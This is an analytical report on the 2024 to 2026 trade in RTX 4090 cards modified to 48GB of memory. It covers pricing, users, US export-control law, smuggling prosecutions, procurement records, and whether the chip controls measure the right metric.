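A worldwide shortage of memory chips changed this calculation. The cost of GDDR6 and GDDR7, the standard types of graphics memory, had risen tenfold by July 2026, according to *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026). The article doesn't mention the 4090's GDDR6X. If its price also rose tenfold, the twelve extra chips would go from $288 to $2,880, nearly as much as a finished card cost in 2025.

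Small workshops may have paid much less. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB* reports that in August a shop was charging $282 to double an RTX 2080 Ti's memory to 22GB. The headline figure is the price per gigabyte added. The job takes eleven new 2GB chips, so the customer pays about $26 per chip including labor, which is almost exactly what a GDDR6X chip cost in 2025. The shop must have had an unusually cheap supply of chips, and other workshops could have one too.

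Donor cards also became more expensive. In May 2026 a price tracker on TweakTown's site showed an ordinary 24GB 4090 at $3,840 in the US, more than the rebuilt card had cost a year earlier. In China in July, the cheapest 5090 was $4,575 and the cheapest 5090D V2, a 24GB version for the Chinese market, was $3,139. By September no 5090 in the US cost less than $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). There seems to be no published price for the 48GB 4090 from late 2026, but with donor cards this expensive, it is very unlikely to have stayed near $3,100.

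### Who uses the cards

Cloud companies were the first known users. Listings from AutoDL, a Chinese platform that rents out GPUs by the hour, revealed the 48GB card in August 2024. TweakTown reported in its headline that such cards rented "for as little as $0.03 per hour", but in the article it gives this price only for the 32GB RTX 4080 Super.

The listing at three cents an hour was probably a promotion or a mistake. The 4080 Super draws up to 320 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost up to 2.6 cents an hour. At its 2025 price of 9,200 yuan (about $1,280), the card would need almost five years of nonstop rental to earn back the purchase, even ignoring electricity. Luo and colleagues calculated a cost of 31 cents an hour for a 5090, ten times as much, counting only hardware and electricity.

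The evidence that small labs use these cards is mostly indirect. It comes from the factory managers' account of their customers and from how well the card suits the labs' work. Academic papers that name a 48GB 4090 as their hardware are hard to find, but authors often write only "RTX 4090", so the scarcity of such papers is weak evidence of how many labs own one.

The cards also reach people outside China. The Russian channel My Computer took one apart, and Hardware Corner tested one. Buyers in many countries could legally get an RTX 6000 Ada instead, and they choose the rebuilt card for its price. In Hardware Corner's list, it costs $65 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $104 for the RTX 6000 Ada and $107 for the ordinary 4090.

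### The sell-off of April 2025

Data centers in China needed to have 70 to 75 percent of their capacity in use to make a profit, but less than 20 percent was in use, according to an April 2025 DigiTimes report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Some had bank loans to repay. Renting out a 48GB card would take three to five years to recover its cost, while refurbishing and selling it brought in cash at once. This fits poorly with the usual explanation for the trade, which is that US controls keep better chips out and Chinese companies make do with rebuilt gaming cards.

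(Tom's Hardware calls these cards "China-specific 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs", which sounds like an Nvidia product, but Nvidia made the 4090D only with 24GB.)

China could have had idle 4090Ds and still been short of AI chips, because training a large model requires fast connections between GPUs that gaming cards don't provide. The report also comes from a single newspaper and covers only "some" data centers. Still, it is hard to argue that a general lack of computing power was driving demand for 48GB cards in the spring of 2025, when their owners couldn't find enough customers to rent them.

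A better explanation is that Nvidia charges a great deal for memory. It sells the same chip with 24GB to gamers and with 48GB to professionals at two or three times the price, and a workshop in any country can undercut the professional card. This would explain the buyers outside China and the Japanese shop, which has no export controls to get around. The US rule probably adds to demand in China by making Nvidia's professional cards hard to get there, which may be why the DigiTimes price range goes up to 40,000 yuan.

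The surplus did not last, at least for the best hardware. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that in June 2026 banned systems from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation were selling on the Chinese black market for twice their original price, up to $1.1 million.

### Successors in 2026

Workshops have since modified other cards, though the evidence that they work varies. The 32GB RTX 4080 is the best-documented memory conversion among them. In August 2026, sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, were asking more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,480) for it, and TweakTown considered it common enough to be a regular part of the market. TweakTown said modders swap in higher-capacity chips, but this is probably wrong. The 4080 already uses the largest GDDR6X chips, so reaching 32GB requires a double-sided board, as the 4090 conversion does.

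The blower versions of the RTX 5090, which workshops were already making in 2025, keep the original 32GB. In May 2026 a third-party shop on JD, one of China's largest online retailers, listed one, but the listing soon disappeared, TweakTown reported.

On September 11, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* described a 96GB version of the 5090 that a Shenzhen manufacturer was offering for $3,888. Dexter (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае*, considers the card technically possible because Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 combines the same GB202 processor with 96GB of memory.

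The $3,888 price is a reason to doubt the Alibaba card. It is lower than the price of the cheapest ordinary 5090 in China two months earlier, even though the seller would also have to buy extra memory chips during a shortage. Nvidia's own 96GB card was selling for $16,000 to $18,000 at the time, so a workshop that could build this one would have no reason to charge so little. Nobody seems to have shown the Alibaba card running. The 96GB "5090" that appeared on Goofish in November is no better evidence if VIK-on is right that it is really a workstation card, which HardverFokusz.hu prices at 16,500 euros or more.

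## What the trade shows about enforcement, 2024 to 2026

The trade in 48GB cards involves at least five kinds of transaction, most of them probably legal. News reports often group them together as a workaround for US export controls.

### What US law makes of each transaction

| Transaction | Position under US export law | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Using a 4090 that reached China before November 17, 2023 | Legal, except for military users | Hardly anyone |
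| Selling a 4090D to China | Legal without a license or notice | BIS, by changing the rule |
| Sending a 4090 to China after that date without notifying BIS | A violation | BIS, the FBI and US prosecutors, if the exporter is within reach |
| Rebuilding or reselling a card inside China | No notice needed for a legal import; a violation if the workshop knows that someone smuggled the card | BIS in theory |
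| Selling a rebuilt card abroad | Depends on the destination | BIS, and customs officers where the card arrives |

Prosecutors usually charge diversion as conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act and its regulations, as in Fox (2025), a Texas complaint by a BIS agent. A violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

The regulations also forbid anyone to buy, sell or service a controlled item they know was exported illegally. That could cover a workshop in Shenzhen that solders a smuggled processor onto a new board. But BIS would have to prove that the workshop knew the processor was exported illegally, and American agents can't make arrests in China. Chinese law does not forbid the imports, according to ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, an interview with Steve Burke, who runs Gamers Nexus. BIS could put the workshop on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that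 need a license to receive US goods, but a listing would have little effect on a business that buys used cards locally.

There seems to be no official ruling on whether a rebuilt card still counts as a gaming product. A workshop that fits a server cooler and advertises the card for AI is arguably marketing it for data centers, but the rule's phrase "designed or marketed" does not specify whose marketing counts. A rebuilt 4090D stays uncontrolled if only Nvidia's marketing counts, but if the workshop's does too, the card's performance density is high enough to require a full license, even for a resale within China.

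The legal status of sales abroad is also unclear. The processor comes from a factory in Taiwan and the new board from China, so US law applies to the card mainly through provisions on foreign goods made with American technology, which depend on the destination. A sale to Germany probably needs no license, while a sale to Russia would need one, because the US has restricted almost all exports of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022. BIS does not seem to have addressed rebuilt cards in either case.

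### The supply chain that Gamers Nexus filmed

For its August 2025 film, published as text in December, Gamers Nexus tried to find one person at each stage of the trade, from the supplier in the US to the user in Hong Kong or China. The US supplier was a Chinese national who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China. ChinaTalk's host says the cards were RTX 4090s from ordinary second-hand sales. A smuggler in the film, apparently the same man, tested cards on a rig in his Toyota Prius as he drove around the western states. Steve Burke of Gamers Nexus thought the smuggler was the only interviewee clearly breaking the law.

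The film is the most direct public evidence that 4090s still reached China after the rule. Removing the processor in the US doesn't make the export legal, and workshops lose nothing when it's removed there because they would discard the original board and cooler anyway. But the film follows only one buyer, so it doesn't give a reliable idea of the volume, and it doesn't show that his processors ended up in 48GB cards.

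The film also shows a repair shop in China building a 48GB card. Burke told ChinaTalk that he realized how important the shop was only while editing. A dead card often needs only a new component that costs a few cents. Shops that can do this kind of work are rare in the United States but common enough in China to keep controlled processors in service for years. The stock of 4090s there therefore shrinks more slowly than one would expect under a ban on new exports, even if the shops have no illegal intent.

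A trader in the cards asked Burke whether the RTX 5090 was banned. When Burke said it was, the man objected that anyone could buy it at the market. Someone like that would be difficult to prosecute for knowingly handling smuggled goods, even if he lived in the US.

When Burke asked whether Nvidia knew about the trade and cared to stop it, several people answered with a Chinese idiom about opening one eye and closing the other, meaning to turn a blind eye. They were traders and users with no inside knowledge of Nvidia, so their answers are better evidence of how relaxed the market is than of what the company knows. According to TechCentral.ie (2025), Nvidia says it sells mainly through partners who ensure compliance and that diverted chips get no support or updates. Withholding support is a weak deterrent for 48GB cards, which never had a warranty and can run on Nvidia's ordinary driver.

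Burke pointed out another way cards might escape the controls. Chinese factories assemble many of Nvidia's cards, and a unit that fails inspection may go into a bin. If someone repairs it later, US customs never had a shipment to check. He had seen one data-center accelerator that appeared to be made of parts from defective units, though he did not document this for the 4090.

### Prosecutions

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting chips to China without a license. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but payments from Hong Kong and China. The announcement describes a chip "designed specifically for AI applications", and TechCentral.ie names the H100, Nvidia's main data-center GPU of 2022. The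 announcement does not mention the RTX 4090, but it also refers to GPUs in general, so some of the shipments may have included 4090s.

A defendant in what is probably the same case pleaded guilty in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*) and received a sentence of a year and a day in June (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The sentence was far below the maximum, although the chips were worth tens of millions of dollars.

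The 4090 appears in coverage of a later case. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The headline of Connor (2026), *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*, includes both gaming cards in the alleged scheme. The 5090's inclusion is hard to explain, because the alleged shipments ran from 2023 to 2024 and Nvidia didn't launch that card until January 2025.

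The 4090 was probably a small part of the case at most. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Eight 4090s at $2,574 each would account for about $21,000 of a server's price, so these servers almost certainly held data-center GPUs.

Most other US cases are also about data-center hardware. Fortune (2026) lists one over 400 A100s that prosecutors say went to China through a fake real-estate company in Florida, and a $2.5 billion case against a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reviews five prosecutions, in which the alleged methods include dummy servers to fool inspectors. Prosecutors have good reason to start with these cases, since a single server can be worth as much as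 a hundred gaming cards. The lack of a prosecution over 48GB cards is therefore weak evidence of how many processors were smuggled to make them.

### Purchase and shipping records

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for restricted chips. In September 2026, it reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026). It also found 50 diverted shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong or the mainland through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

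The report's summary does not mention 4090s in either group. The 56 chips averaged about $30,000 each, so they can't be mostly gaming cards. The shipments averaged $268,000, which could be the price of one server with data-center GPUs or a pallet of about a hundred 4090s, so the value alone doesn't show whether they contained 4090s.

The 4090 does appear in an earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Shanghai Maritime University sought ten of the cards in a tender, along with two A800 data-center GPUs, for the remote control of a container terminal. The tender had not yet led to a contract, so the cards are probably not among the 56. A supplier could also have filled the order legally with cards imported before the rule. C4ADS lists the university because the university has supplied a research institute under a state-owned defense manufacturer, and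 the ban on military users could apply in this case even to legally imported cards.

A company called Urumqi Jiangsuan issued a tender for a much larger order in Xinjiang, in western China, probably in June 2025. It planned a computing center with 12,000 RTX 4090s, more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers with Chinese-made Huawei processors. The tender does not prove that anyone delivered the cards, but it suggests that interest in 4090s went beyond small labs.

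C4ADS thinks its totals almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named in the records. This applies even more to gaming cards, which are cheap enough to buy without a public contract.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The US government changed its AI chip policy several times in these two years, but rarely to address gaming cards. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. According to Live in the Future, the limits for this review are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500GB per second, and the sales carry a 25 percent surcharge. A 4090 is far below both limits.

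Under the new policy, an exporter still has to notify BIS before sending a 4090 to China, even though BIS will now consider licenses for a chip that is three times as fast and has six times the memory.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer was headquartered in the US. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in the Los Angeles case had said that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license at the time. The change closes that gap. It is unclear whether "advanced chips" includes gaming cards above the TPP threshold. Even if it does, the rule would cover only one of the three transit countries in the C4ADS shipments, leaving out Vietnam and India.

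A week later BIS added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). According to C4ADS, Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since 2022. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had taken place.

Megaspeed's Entity List listing may not cover every chip. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, sees a gap, while Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes a license requirement "for all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. They can both be right, because a slower chip made in Taiwan and shipped from Asia, plausibly the 4090D, may not be subject to those regulations. The question matters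 little to the workshops, because they can buy 4090Ds in China and nobody has publicly connected Megaspeed with the 4090 trade.

None of these changes deals with what happens after a gaming card has arrived. A workshop can still double its memory without asking BIS.

### The IAPS forecast

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied the problem before OpenAI had released GPT-5. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* simulates how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035, in three scenarios:

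- **Baseline:** Buyers import cards legally but avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if US controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and the policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- **Massive investment:** Buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because BIS would react, and used it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** Buyers have less legal access and have to smuggle some of their cards.

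IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number by "half an order of magnitude", or roughly two-thirds. Such a stockpile could be used to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but would not be enough to keep up with the best new models. Its computing power would probably be a fifth or less of that from China's own AI chips.

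So far, IAPS's account of the small users and the workshops looks right. There is no public sign of a stockpile of hundreds of thousands of cards, and even the Urumqi plan would have reached only 12,000. One reason may be that buyers could get data-center chips, which are better. IAPS had said that demand for gaming cards would depend partly on how easily buyers could smuggle those chips, and smuggling them turned out to be fairly easy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

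IAPS also expected data-center GPUs to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. The H100 has three times the 4090's TPP, but in the 16-bit mode that developers often prefer for training, its peak speed is six times as high, and it has much faster links to other GPUs. The 2025 estimate therefore probably understated data-center GPUs' advantage in large clusters.

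Its main advice to BIS was to keep the distinction between gaming and data-center products for the time being, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. Its other recommendations were that BIS monitor where the cards went and refuse the license exception to blacklisted companies and for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI workloads. BIS has kept the distinction. It publishes no count of the cards, so it is hard to tell from outside whether it monitors them.

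IAPS also asked manufacturers to make gaming cards more clearly different from data-center products. The 48GB card shows how difficult that is, because the only differences a workshop can't remove are those in the chip itself, such as the lack of a fast connection to other GPUs.

### The scale in H100s

The largest reported output of a single factory was about 4,000 dismantled cards in one month. If all of them were 4090s, their combined TPP equals that of

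4,000 × 5,285 ÷ 15,824 = about 1,340 H100s

In the preferred training mode, the equivalent is about 670. Even using the higher count, the factory would take 41 years at this rate to match Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Twenty such factories would take two years, and there is no evidence that so many exist.

The comparison also overstates the workshops' contribution. Turning a gaming card into an AI card matters to the buyer, but it adds nothing to China's total computing power, which rises only when another processor crosses the border.

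### Leaks, weak substitutes or the wrong measure

A rebuilt 48GB card on sale in Shenzhen gives critics of enforcement poor evidence that the controls leak, since its processor could have come from a 4090D or from a 4090 imported before the rule. Smuggling is real, and the buyer in the Gamers Nexus film shows that it includes 4090s. But the case for serious leaks rests on the data-center GPUs in the indictments and in Epoch AI's estimate, not on the 48GB card.

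One could also argue that the cards show the controls working, because buyers who would have preferred an H100 have to settle for something worse. A professor told Burke that with a slower device he would just wait another day or two for his results, and Burke conceded to ChinaTalk that such a delay is partly what the US government wants. The argument is fairly good for large-scale training, where gaming cards are weakest, but less convincing for the trade as a whole. People outside China buy the cards too, because they are cheap, and Chinese companies with enough money have been able to get smuggled H100s.

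The 48GB card is better evidence that the controls measure the wrong thing, because workshops doubled the 4090's memory without changing its score under the US formula. Burke complained that the formula uses a chip's advertised speed and ignores memory capacity and bandwidth, which often decide how useful a card is. The H20, a data-center chip that Nvidia designed for China, is a more serious example. Its TPP is 2,368, less than half the 4090's, yet *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts it 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference because of its fast memory.

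The strongest objection to a memory limit is that it would not have stopped the 48GB cards, because BIS would have applied it at the border, where they still had 24GB. To prevent the conversion, the US would also have to control ordinary graphics memory, as it has controlled the stacked memory used in data-center GPUs since December 2024. A control on new chips might be enforceable, because Micron, an American company, is the only maker of GDDR6X. But workshops can also take the memory from broken cards, which are already plentiful in China.
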